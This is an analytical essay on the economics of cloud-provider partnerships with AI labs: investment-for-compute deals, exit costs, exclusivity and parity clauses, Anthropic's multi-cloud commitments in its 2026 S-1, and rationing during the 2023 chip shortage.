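| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, plus anything attached to the latest $4 billion of investment |
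| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one company had said publicly that separate teams decided on them. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among the reasons for its partnership.

Shares do little by themselves to keep a lab on one cloud, since a shareholder also gains when the lab finds a cheaper supplier. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, still describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly "strategic business partners". What comes with the shares, including the prospect of more money, ties the lab to its provider. The FTC staff noted that a lab might have to stay on its investor's cloud to receive the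 next investment. Altman seems to have had this in mind in 2021, when he wanted Microsoft to make money quickly so that it would invest again.

Providers also take a share of the labs' revenue. According to press reports that the staff cite, this can include revenue from a lab's own API, the interface that lets other companies' software call its models. A lab with that term pays its provider even on sales that don't use the provider's cloud, so selling directly doesn't fully free it from the provider.

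The staff saw circular spending as a possible way for providers to limit their losses. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in a lab, gets all of it back as cloud revenue and spends $2 billion delivering the service. If the lab then fails and its shares become worthless, the provider loses $2 billion, half of what it invested. Its cloud division will still have reported $4 billion in extra sales.

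The lab may also do well, as long as the provider's price is fair. If another cloud would have supplied the same computing for $3 billion, the lab has in effect sold $4 billion of shares for $3 billion.

The $2 billion figure is right only if the provider had no better use for the chips. In a shortage, it might have rented the same machines to other customers for $4 billion. Serving the lab would then have cost it that much in lost sales, and it would have received no discount on its stake. Cloud providers did face a shortage of AI chips in 2023 and 2024, so circular spending probably gave them a smaller discount on the labs' shares in those years than the simple calculation suggests.

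In one newer deal, Broadcom, a chip designer, leases equipment to Anthropic and also lends it the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, in place of the quarterly rent. Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. The normal interest rate is 9% a year, added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. This is circular spending in the form of a loan, and unlike an investor, a lender has a claim to repayment even if the lab's shares do badly.

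### Minimum payments

The commitments that the FTC staff listed are small compared with recent ones. Anthropic's first reported commitment to Amazon, in September 2023, was $4 billion over five years. In its 2026 filing, the commitment is $110 billion through April 2036. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) also reports commitments of at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, based on an amended version of the filing. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity.

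The terms for ending a compute deal matter as much as the total spending it commits a lab to. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can end its agreement with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, so a fall in demand for Claude would not release it. It can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered.

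Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, which supplies it with Nvidia-based capacity, are worth up to $120.5 billion, more than any single minimum commitment except Google's. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, the notice period would cost Anthropic some $9 billion, so its $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft binds it more tightly. SpaceXAI could also withdraw the capacity at equally short notice.

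Suppliers can also make future funding depend on current purchases. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion more, which Zinner says will come in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones in their commercial agreements. Google's offer of up to $20 billion depends partly on conditions in compute agreements with third parties and partly on Anthropic's revenue. A lab that slowed its purchases to save cash could lose access to financing just when it needed it.

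Anthropic has little guaranteed revenue from its own customers to cover its compute bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, fall due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown 14-fold in a year, so it may well meet these obligations. But a lab with obligations this large has to keep growing, and it can't easily decide to train fewer or smaller models for a while.

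### Exclusivity, parity and discounts

A minimum payment sets how much a lab must buy from one provider, and an exclusivity clause stops it from buying from anyone else. In January 2023, Microsoft reaffirmed its 2019 exclusivity over OpenAI and announced that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. While that clause lasted, OpenAI could not accept a better offer from Google or Amazon unless Microsoft agreed.

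Parity clauses are a less obvious way to hold a lab to its provider. The FTC staff found that at least one partnership required the lab to offer models on the provider's cloud that matched those on the lab's own API. The lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on the provider's cloud, or keep substantially better models for customers who came to it directly. Other terms required parity with rival clouds. One provider wrote that its "core ask" was to receive models and updates at the same time as others, but it also sought parity in features, support, regional availability, prices, marketing and the pay of sales staff.

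A parity clause leaves the lab free to sign with a second provider but gives it less to offer one. Suppose a lab wants scarce chips from a new cloud and offers its next model a month early in return. If the first provider has a right to parity, the lab must give it the model on the same day, so the new cloud gets no head start. The lab then has to pay for the chips another way, most likely with cash or shares, which young labs can least afford to give up.

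Discounts probably hold a lab less firmly than either kind of clause. OpenAI got a steep discount from Microsoft in 2016 but moved to Google within two years. The FTC staff found that some of the discounts in the three partnerships were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. For scale, Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU machines to customers who committed for three years. Staff did not study what other large customers negotiated in private, so it is unclear whether the partnership discounts were rewards for partnership or ordinary bulk prices.

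### What the provider learns

A lab can expect decent treatment from a provider that needs it. Nadella worried about that need when he wrote that Microsoft was taking a massive dependency on OpenAI. Several deal terms described in the FTC documents make a provider need its lab less, which weakens any threat by the lab to leave.

The most direct tie is a right to the lab's technology. In more than one partnership, the provider had access to core assets such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with a right to test or sell them. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Executives at another company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to spend twice by building models themselves while also investing in a lab. The FTC staff also quote Nadella telling an interviewer in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared overnight,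 "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Even if a lab in that position takes its future work elsewhere, the provider keeps its rights to what the lab has already built.

Providers also receive information that would otherwise be hard to get. At least one had a contractual right to its lab's financial and performance data, and one tracked its lab's weekly revenue. One had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another valued the partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", because knowing what a frontier lab will want helps a cloud company decide what kind of data centres to build. All three providers make models that compete with their labs' models, and one wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Staff described this access to information as an advantage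 that providers could use, but did not establish that anyone had misused it. The labs gained information too, and at least one sought or planned to seek training data from its provider's products.

Employees carry much of the knowledge between the companies. At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who could spend most of their time at the partner and develop products there. One company called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. The labs received help in return, including regular meetings to fix problems blocking their work. Such shared skills are specific assets in Williamson's sense. An engineer's knowledge of why one provider's network slows down during a training run is worth less to the lab after it moves to another network.

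Distribution also ties a lab to its provider. Each provider runs a service that offers its cloud customers models from many companies. DoorDash, for example, uses Amazon's service, Bedrock, for the models behind its voice assistant. These services bring a lab business customers it would struggle to reach alone, but some of the lab's income then passes through the provider. Zinner gives an example from Anthropic's filing, which lists $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans from Amazon to the lab. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

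### Chips and software that do not travel

Moving to another provider that rents out the same chips is fairly limited work. The lab has to copy its data, rebuild its storage and scheduling systems, and test everything on a new network. If it also changes the type of chip, it has to rewrite the software that interacts directly with the hardware. Nvidia's platform for writing such software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers used it. Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia.

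The FTC staff pointed out that a lab can rent Nvidia chips from many companies, but that Amazon and Google offered their own chips only through their own clouds. A lab that relied on those chips therefore could not change clouds without also changing chips. This has since become less true of Google's TPUs. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to buy TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and that Google is only one of the companies supplying it.

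Joint chip design ties a lab more closely to its provider. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, on future generations of Trainium. A participant in one of the three partnerships estimated that such work had improved the performance providers got for their money. At least one provider also wanted to keep a major lab from training solely on a competitor's chips. The lab benefits too, because its models should be cheaper to train on a chip that suits them. But it gets that saving only on that chip, so a better fit means it gives up more if it leaves the provider.

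The staff have only one measurement of how long switching takes, from OpenAI's move to Azure. OpenAI promised in July 2019 to move its services there. The staff found a change to OpenAI's public code made 17 months later, in December 2020, with the note "move to azure", and concluded that the migration was still under way at that point.

This is weak evidence for a high switching cost. The change was to the code for GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI had long surpassed, and a busy lab might well leave such a job until last. By then OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on Azure. So a full move can take well over a year, but OpenAI did its most important work on the new cloud much sooner. Its new provider was also paying for the move and building a machine to suit OpenAI's needs. A lab that left against its provider's wishes could not count on such help from that provider.

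Cloud companies may also charge customers "egress fees" to take their data out. In a summary of the study, the FTC staff listed these fees, committed spending and cloud credits among the contract features whose effects they had not yet worked out.

### The price of leaving

Suppose a lab has three years left on a contract at $1 billion a year, so staying costs $3 billion. If it leaves now, it owes its provider $1.5 billion and must spend another $0.2 billion moving its software. That is $1.7 billion before it has bought any computing. For the lab to save money by switching, a rival has to supply the same three years for less than $1.3 billion, about 57% below the current price.

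The discount a rival must offer equals the cost of leaving divided by the spending that remains, which here is 1.7 ÷ 3. Changing the terms of the example shows which cost matters more:

| What the lab pays to leave | Rival must charge less than | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion to the provider, $0.2 billion to move | $1.3 billion | 57% |
| $1.5 billion to the provider, nothing to move | $1.5 billion | 50% |
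| Nothing to the provider, $0.2 billion to move | $2.8 billion | 7% |
| All $3 billion to the provider, $0.2 billion to move | No price is low enough | – |

With these numbers, the contract is nearly all that keeps the lab with its provider. Anthropic's spending minimums with Google and Amazon come closest to the last row, because Anthropic has to make up any shortfall. Even free computing from a rival would not save it money on the spending those contracts cover.

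However, the $0.2 billion figure leaves out delay. If moving delayed a lab's next model by several months, the lost sales could easily exceed the engineering bill, and the technical costs would then matter much more than they appear to in the table.

When the contract runs out, the exit payment disappears and only the cost of moving remains. If the provider offers another three years at the same price, a rival then needs to be only 7% cheaper for the move to be worthwhile. A provider that wants to keep the lab therefore has good reason to propose a new deal before the old one ends, preferably with a new investment attached. Microsoft invested again in OpenAI in 2021 and 2023, which fits this pattern, but the lab's need for money explains those rounds at least as well.

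A fast-growing lab can also reduce its dependence on a provider by buying additional computing elsewhere, if its contract isn't exclusive. If the lab in the example needs $3 billion of computing a year instead of $1 billion, it can keep paying its provider the agreed $1 billion and buy the rest from others without owing an exit payment. Within a year or two, the original provider supplies only a third of the lab's computing, and the lab has never broken the contract. Committed spend keeps a lab's existing work with the provider, while exclusivity keeps its new work there too. This made exclusivity a much stronger constraint on labs whose needs multiplied as quickly as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did.

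### The case for long contracts

A more favourable explanation for these terms is also possible: nobody would build enough data centres without them. The FTC staff cite Hood's remarks to investors in July 2024 that Microsoft had made $19 billion of capital expenditures in one quarter, nearly all of it for cloud computing and AI. Roughly half went on data centres and similar infrastructure that Microsoft expected to earn money from over the next 15 years and beyond, and most of the rest went on servers. A company that builds on this scale for customers who can leave next month takes a very large risk, so it will build less or charge more, either of which hurts the lab.

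A five-year commitment covers only a third of a data centre's 15-year life, so the provider still carries much of the risk. This is the kind of contract that Williamson's theory predicts. The staff noted that partnerships can sometimes be better for competition than mergers, the usual alternative. The labs also got computing power they could hardly have bought otherwise. At least one company in the study believed that only a few developers could push beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing power to do it.

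The staff were less sure that the labs had chosen freely. Cloud providers were by far the largest source of both money and computing for the two labs. It was unclear whether a lab could have obtained either without accepting the other terms. A lab that needed both may have agreed to a longer commitment than it would have signed for computing alone.

One provider's own papers weaken the argument that long contracts exist to cover risk, because the provider estimated that risk to be rather small. It noted that if its lab could not raise more money, the provider would at least recover what it had spent on equipment. In the improbable case of a default, it could resell the capacity or use it internally.

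Whether an exit payment is reasonable also depends on how easily the provider can rent the chips to someone else. If nobody else wanted the lab's chips in the second illustration, the provider would lose up to $3 billion of revenue when the lab left, and $1.5 billion would be a lenient settlement. If the provider could rent them out the next day at the same price, it would lose nothing, and the payment would only deter the lab from leaving. Providers were much closer to the second case while customers were waiting months for AI chips, but that may not last. A cluster that a lab abandons during a glut could be worth very little. Some of Anthropic's commitments run into the mid-2030s, and nobody knows what today's chips will be worth by then.

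The provider's investment is a better argument for minimum payments than for exclusivity or parity. A lab that pays its minimum in full has repaid the provider as agreed, even if it also buys compute elsewhere. The provider might reply that it also shares engineers and chip designs, which the lab could take to a competitor. That is a fair worry, but a clause protecting the shared designs would address it and still let the lab rent ordinary GPUs from someone else.

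## How did Anthropic come to have several providers?

Anthropic named first Google and then Amazon as its main cloud provider, but none of its announced deals excluded other providers. By late 2026 it was buying computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and it ran its Claude models on chips from four designers. Anthropic is a useful comparison with OpenAI because former OpenAI employees founded it and it built similar models with similar compute needs, but under very different contracts. The founders may have planned it that way, or they may just have been raising money when several rich companies wanted to partner with an AI lab.

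### Early money without data centres

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others. That May it raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on the dangers of AI. In April 2022 it raised another $580 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

None of Anthropic's main investors sold cloud computing, so none had a reason to tie the lab to a particular cloud. Anthropic had about $700 million before it had a product to sell, some 18 times what Musk gave OpenAI in total. It could therefore rent from Amazon as an ordinary customer and put off choosing a partner. FTX, its largest backer, went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic kept the money it had received but could expect no more from FTX, just as the cost of competing was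 about to rise sharply.

### Google, then Amazon, then Google again

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of roughly 10%, on terms that required Anthropic to spend the money on Google's cloud. Anthropic called Google its "preferred" provider, and Google said it would build clusters of TPUs (its own AI chips) and GPUs for the lab.

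Amazon followed in September 2023, promising to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and had paid the full amount by March 2024. Besides its $4 billion commitment to AWS, Anthropic agreed to build future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips and made AWS its "primary" provider for critical work. About a month after Amazon's first deal, Google promised to invest up to another $2 billion in Anthropic. In November 2024 Amazon doubled its investment to $8 billion, and Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner.

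"Preferred" and "primary" are much weaker terms than "exclusive", so Anthropic could offer Amazon the top position among its providers and remain a Google customer, an option OpenAI did not have after 2019.

Amazon's position in 2023 was similar to Microsoft's in 2019. It was rich, had no leading lab of its own, and needed a demanding customer for its chip, as Microsoft had for Azure. Google's motives are less clear, since it already had one of the world's best labs. It may have wanted an outside customer for its TPUs, or it may not have wanted Amazon to have Anthropic to itself.

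### Microsoft and Nvidia join

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic expanded its arrangement with Google in a deal for up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a funding round on 18 November 2025 in which Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure. Microsoft had backed Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, and had renegotiated its contract with OpenAI three weeks earlier.

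Money can pass through more companies in this deal than in the earlier ones before it returns to the investor. Nvidia pays Anthropic for shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. But the investments would also cover a smaller share of the computing bill than before. Amazon's $4 billion in 2023 matched Anthropic's entire commitment to AWS. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia offered up to $15 billion against a $30 billion commitment to Azure, so at least half of that spending would have to come from elsewhere, such as customers or other shareholders.

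### The rush of 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. Its computing capacity did not keep up, and Anthropic admitted that the growth had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours.

In the same announcement, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and several generations of Trainium. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion later. Even the full $25 billion would cover only about a quarter of Anthropic's commitment. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement from March and offered up to $30 billion more.

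Anthropic's *Form S-1* gives lower figures for the money still to come, $15 billion from Amazon and $20 billion from Google. A funding round in May probably explains the difference. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that the round included $15 billion that cloud providers had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. If the other $10 billion came from Google, the round would account for the whole difference.

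Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, is to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital. Anthropic says its agreement with Google and Broadcom is for 5 gigawatts.

The SpaceX deal was unlike the others. In May 2026 Anthropic leased GPU capacity in Colossus, which xAI had built to train a competing model. The terms, which SpaceX disclosed when it prepared its own share offering, were $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or up to $45 billion, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX bought no Anthropic shares as part of the lease. After further agreements until October, Anthropic expected to reach the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, in December 2026. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined, so SpaceX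 may well be receiving the largest monthly payments of any supplier, even though its contract is the loosest.

| Date | Supplier or investor | Money offered to Anthropic | What Anthropic agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Google | About $300 million | Google Cloud services, reportedly with the same money |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | $4 billion of AWS services over five years |
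| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | At least $3 billion of Google Cloud services in all |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | AWS becomes the primary training partner |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $15 billion | $30 billion of Azure services |
| March 2026 | Google | $10 billion, then up to $30 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033, after later amendments |
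| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | None | $1.25 billion a month, cancellable |

### Nine hundred billion dollars

The S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 listed the main agreements individually but left the total blank, and reporters added them up differently. Forlini (2026) counted $542 billion to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Kahn counted as much as $750 billion, including chip leases, and Mowshowitz (2026) counted roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These estimates were all lower than the total of about $895.4 billion that Anthropic added a week later, which Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

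That total covers purchases and leases of every kind, nearly all of them for computing. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects about half, $451.6 billion, to fall before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The schedule is that long mostly because of what is being leased. Anthropic's chip leases run for about five years, but some of its power agreements run for 20, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

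The headline figure leaves out a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. It also includes about $213.8 billion that may never come due. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the agreements behind that amount either give someone a right to cancel or depend on a condition, such as a supplier raising money or finding a site. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller company that rents out GPUs, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

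Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owes over the following 12 months. It then raised a record $81.3 billion when its shares began trading in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so it is in no immediate danger of missing a payment. Judging whether it can make later payments requires forecasts. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. If Anthropic kept to that rule while committing to $900 billion, its middle forecast must be extremely high.

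### One lab, several kinds of chip

Any AI chip can, in principle, do the arithmetic in a neural network, but each kind needs its own instructions. Developers write the model in a general programming framework, and a compiler translates it into instructions for one kind of chip. Engineers often hand-write the parts that take longest to run, especially the routines that multiply large tables of numbers. A fast routine for Trainium is no use on a TPU, because the two chips store and move data differently.

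A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split it across thousands of chips. They try to put the pieces that exchange the most data close together, and the best layout depends on how the cluster connects its chips. A lab that has found a good layout for a TPU cluster has to look for another one on Trainium.

For these reasons a single large training run normally stays on one kind of chip in one cluster, where every chip can keep the same pace. Training "across" several chip families usually means doing different jobs on different hardware. One model might train on Trainium while researchers run experiments on TPUs, and customers' questions go to whichever machines have room. Anthropic has built software that assigns work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that the company told investors this took "years of significant investment".

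In November 2024 Anthropic said that its engineers were working with Amazon's chip designers to write low-level routines for Trainium chips, and were contributing to Amazon's Neuron software. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips.

Mistakes are also harder to find when a model runs on several platforms. In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users, and Anthropic later published an account of three overlapping bugs. One was a faulty setting on its TPU servers that occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. Another was a hidden flaw in the TPU compiler that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Neither could have occurred on Trainium or Nvidia chips, so users' reports of bad answers varied confusingly. Anthropic's engineers have to check every change on each platform, while a lab with one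 kind of chip checks it once.

Whether supporting another chip family saves money depends on the size of the lab. Suppose it costs $200 million a year, mostly in engineers' pay, and makes a quarter of the lab's computing 10% cheaper. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so it would save nearly $1 billion a year, almost five times the cost. A lab with a compute bill of $500 million would save only $12.5 million, for a net loss of $187.5 million. These numbers are only illustrative, but the engineering cost is largely fixed, so larger labs benefit more from having a choice of chips.

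### Deliberate choice or good timing?

By this reasoning, Anthropic took on TPUs and Trainium well before it was large enough for them to be worthwhile. One possible explanation is that its founders wanted to avoid OpenAI's position. They had worked there in 2019 and 2020, while Microsoft acquired exclusive cloud rights and then an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Anthropic's later behaviour fits this explanation. It stayed free to use other providers through every funding round, and it now advertises Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

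There is less evidence from the founders. In 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he and his colleagues had not left OpenAI because they disliked the Microsoft deal, though he recalled much discussion about how to do it. They may still have learned from OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, but his denial weakens the claim that they designed Anthropic in reaction to it. Anthropic's unusual chips don't prove a strategy either, because they came with the investors' money. Google offered TPUs, and Amazon wanted its own chips used. A lab that accepted the best terms from each would have ended up with the same mix.

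Timing explains more of what happened in 2023. When OpenAI needed a backer in 2019, Microsoft was probably the only company with both the money and the motive. By 2023 ChatGPT had shown what a frontier lab could be worth, and Microsoft's exclusive rights had taken the most famous one off the market. Amazon and Google both wanted a stake in the labs that remained. The best evidence is Google's second offer, a month after Amazon's, because Google was willing to pay again for a lab that had just ranked it below a competitor.

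The order of the deals may have mattered too. Google was already a shareholder and supplier when Amazon invested, so Amazon could not have had exclusivity without persuading Anthropic to drop Google. If Amazon had come first, offering $4 billion while Anthropic's largest early backer was in bankruptcy, it could have asked for more. It is impossible to say whether Anthropic would have agreed.

There is no public record of Anthropic refusing an exclusive offer at a higher price, which would be good evidence that it deliberately chose to have several providers. A lawsuit exposed OpenAI's negotiations, but no similar case has exposed Anthropic's, so no public emails show how close its founders came to signing a different deal. On what is known, the founders deserve credit for keeping their freedom to use several providers, but they had that freedom because the cloud companies were competing.

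By 2026, Anthropic was short of compute and bought it wherever it could, including from a company run by Musk. Neither explanation is needed for these purchases, because a lab with no interest in diversification would have done much the same.

### Independence, or several dependencies at once?

Having several suppliers protects Anthropic against any one of them. If Amazon raised its prices or withheld capacity, Anthropic could move some of its work to machines it already knows how to use, without the long migration a single-provider lab would face. Suppliers also depend on Anthropic for revenue. Its $110 billion minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the cloud contracts AWS has signed but not yet fulfilled, by Sean's calculation. SpaceX received 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a customer it did not name, which Bloomberg reported to be Anthropic.

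But this protection requires spare capacity elsewhere, and in a shortage there may be none. Moving work from Amazon to Google also would not release Anthropic from its minimum at AWS.

Flexible contracts are also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter. The short-term compute, together with $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, turned an operating profit into a loss of $567 million.

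Anthropic could also lose its flexible capacity at a bad time. SpaceX can give notice from early 2027, but Cape Fear Advisors point out that nearly all of the payments under Anthropic's conditional contracts fall after September of that year, which suggests that much of the capacity under those contracts will arrive later. SpaceX seems unlikely to give up such a large customer unless it needs the chips for its own models or finds someone who will pay more.

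The suppliers are less separate than a list of their names suggests. Nvidia's chips are behind the SpaceX capacity and much of what Azure offers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the main processors for Nvidia, Google and Amazon alike, so a disruption there would hit all three chip families. Google appears in several places at once:

| Company | What it does for Anthropic | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
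| Google | Rents out computing, supplies TPUs and backs data-centre rents | Shareholder, customer and rival lab |
| Amazon | Rents out computing and designs Trainium | Shareholder, lender, customer and rival developer |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing | Shareholder, customer and rival developer |
| Broadcom | Supplies TPU systems and supports their financing | Lender |
| SpaceX | Rents out Nvidia-based computing | Rival lab |

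Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Its main response to these risks is Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease chips and dedicated data centres through partners who find the land and power and run the sites. Forlini reports that rent under these leases comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic expects to spend a growing share of its computing investment on Direct.

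Leasing this way shifts Anthropic's dependence from the cloud contract to the financing behind it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes such a lease for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover much of the lenders' loss on $30 billion of that debt. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected part pays 8.5%. The gap is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

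Google gives similar support for the buildings. Five data-centre projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build capacity that Fluidstack, a data-centre company, will rent and pass on to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Investors did accept $4.5 billion of Anthropic's risk without a guarantee from Broadcom, so the lab has some credit of its own, but most of the money came on better terms because suppliers backed it. Broadcom can take over the chip lease after a default, and Google can take over the building's lease at one of the sites. If Anthropic ran out of money, its suppliers could therefore end up controlling the machines that were supposed to make it less dependent on them.

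A fall in demand would be harder for Anthropic to handle than a dispute with any one provider, because it would owe minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at the same time, as well as rent. In OpenAI's early years, Microsoft had put in most of the money and would have borne most of the loss, so it had a strong reason to rescue the lab. Anthropic's suppliers share the risk, so each could wait for another to step in first.

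## How did access to chips decide which other labs could compete?

Cloud companies competed to supply Anthropic in 2023, while most other AI developers struggled to rent enough chips. Nvidia decided how many of its chips each cloud company received, and gave fewer to those designing rival chips. The cloud companies then gave priority to customers that made large, long-term commitments, which kept many small developers away from the frontier. Chip access explains less about the better-funded labs, because at least one had plenty of chips and still lost its leaders to a richer company.

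### The shortage of 2023 and 2024

Most developers wanted the H100, which was then Nvidia's fastest AI chip and cost about $35,000. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), which draws on conversations with cloud executives and researchers, reports that by August 2023 Azure and Google Cloud had effectively run out for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and AWS was close to running out. An anonymous source said that Microsoft was making its own employees queue for GPUs, probably because OpenAI was using so many.

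Supply could not catch up with demand quickly. TSMC made every H100, and it could produce enough processors but lacked the capacity to package them by joining each one to its fast memory. A chip took roughly six months from the start of production to sale, so an order placed in early 2023, after ChatGPT's success, would not arrive until the second half of the year.

The same account gives rough guesses of how many H100s each group of buyers wanted: 50,000 for OpenAI, 22,000 for Inflection, at least 25,000 for Meta, about 30,000 for each big cloud company, and 10,000 each for Anthropic, Mistral and Character.AI. With the smaller clouds, the total came to about 432,000 chips, worth $15 billion. The guesses count some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the lab that would rent them, but even half the total would have been far more than Nvidia could deliver at the time. Its entire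 data-centre revenue in the three months to April 2023 was $4.28 billion.

A seller with more demand than supply can normally raise its price until the two match. Nvidia raised prices somewhat, but it also chose among its customers, so a buyer with enough money could still go without chips. AMD, the main alternative, was little help. One cloud executive thought the software work of moving to AMD's chips might delay a lab by two months. An engineer thought the delay would be much shorter, but AMD seemed to have few suitable chips to sell.

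### Why large commitments came first

The cloud companies rationed too. In internal documents that the FTC collected, one provider complained that GPUs were being "disproportionately used by a few large customers who are getting steep discounts", and said this was driving "hoarding behavior". A customer that doubts it can get chips next month has good reason to keep even its idle ones, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

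In 2023 a cloud provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups who need bursts of GPU capacity". These start-ups wanted to train or adapt models but could not commit to long contracts. Developers reported waiting several months for chips on the major clouds, and one said it was "literally not possible" to get AI servers without an existing contract or paying in advance. The FTC staff date these reports to late 2023, but the news article they cite appeared in April 2023, so the queues had probably formed within months of ChatGPT's release.

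A provider might turn away a customer who offers more per hour if another will commit for longer. Suppose, using invented prices, that a provider owns 1,000 H100s. One lab offers $2 per chip-hour for three years, or about $53 million. A start-up offers $3 but needs the chips for only a month, which would bring in about $2.2 million. To earn as much as the lab would pay, the provider would have to rent out all the chips at $3 for 24 of the 36 months. That would have been easy in 2023, but the provider had to guess whether the shortage would last into 2025 and 2026. The long contract passes that risk to the lab. It also reassures lenders, which mattered a great deal to cloud companies that were buying chips with borrowed money.

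Cloud companies that owned shares in a lab had a further reason to put it first, since they gained if it beat its competitors. FTC staff raised the possibility that providers would hold back chips from other labs for this reason, but did not establish that any had. In a shortage, it is hard to tell whether this was the motive, because the favoured lab was usually also the largest customer, and a provider with no shares in it would have wanted its business just as much.

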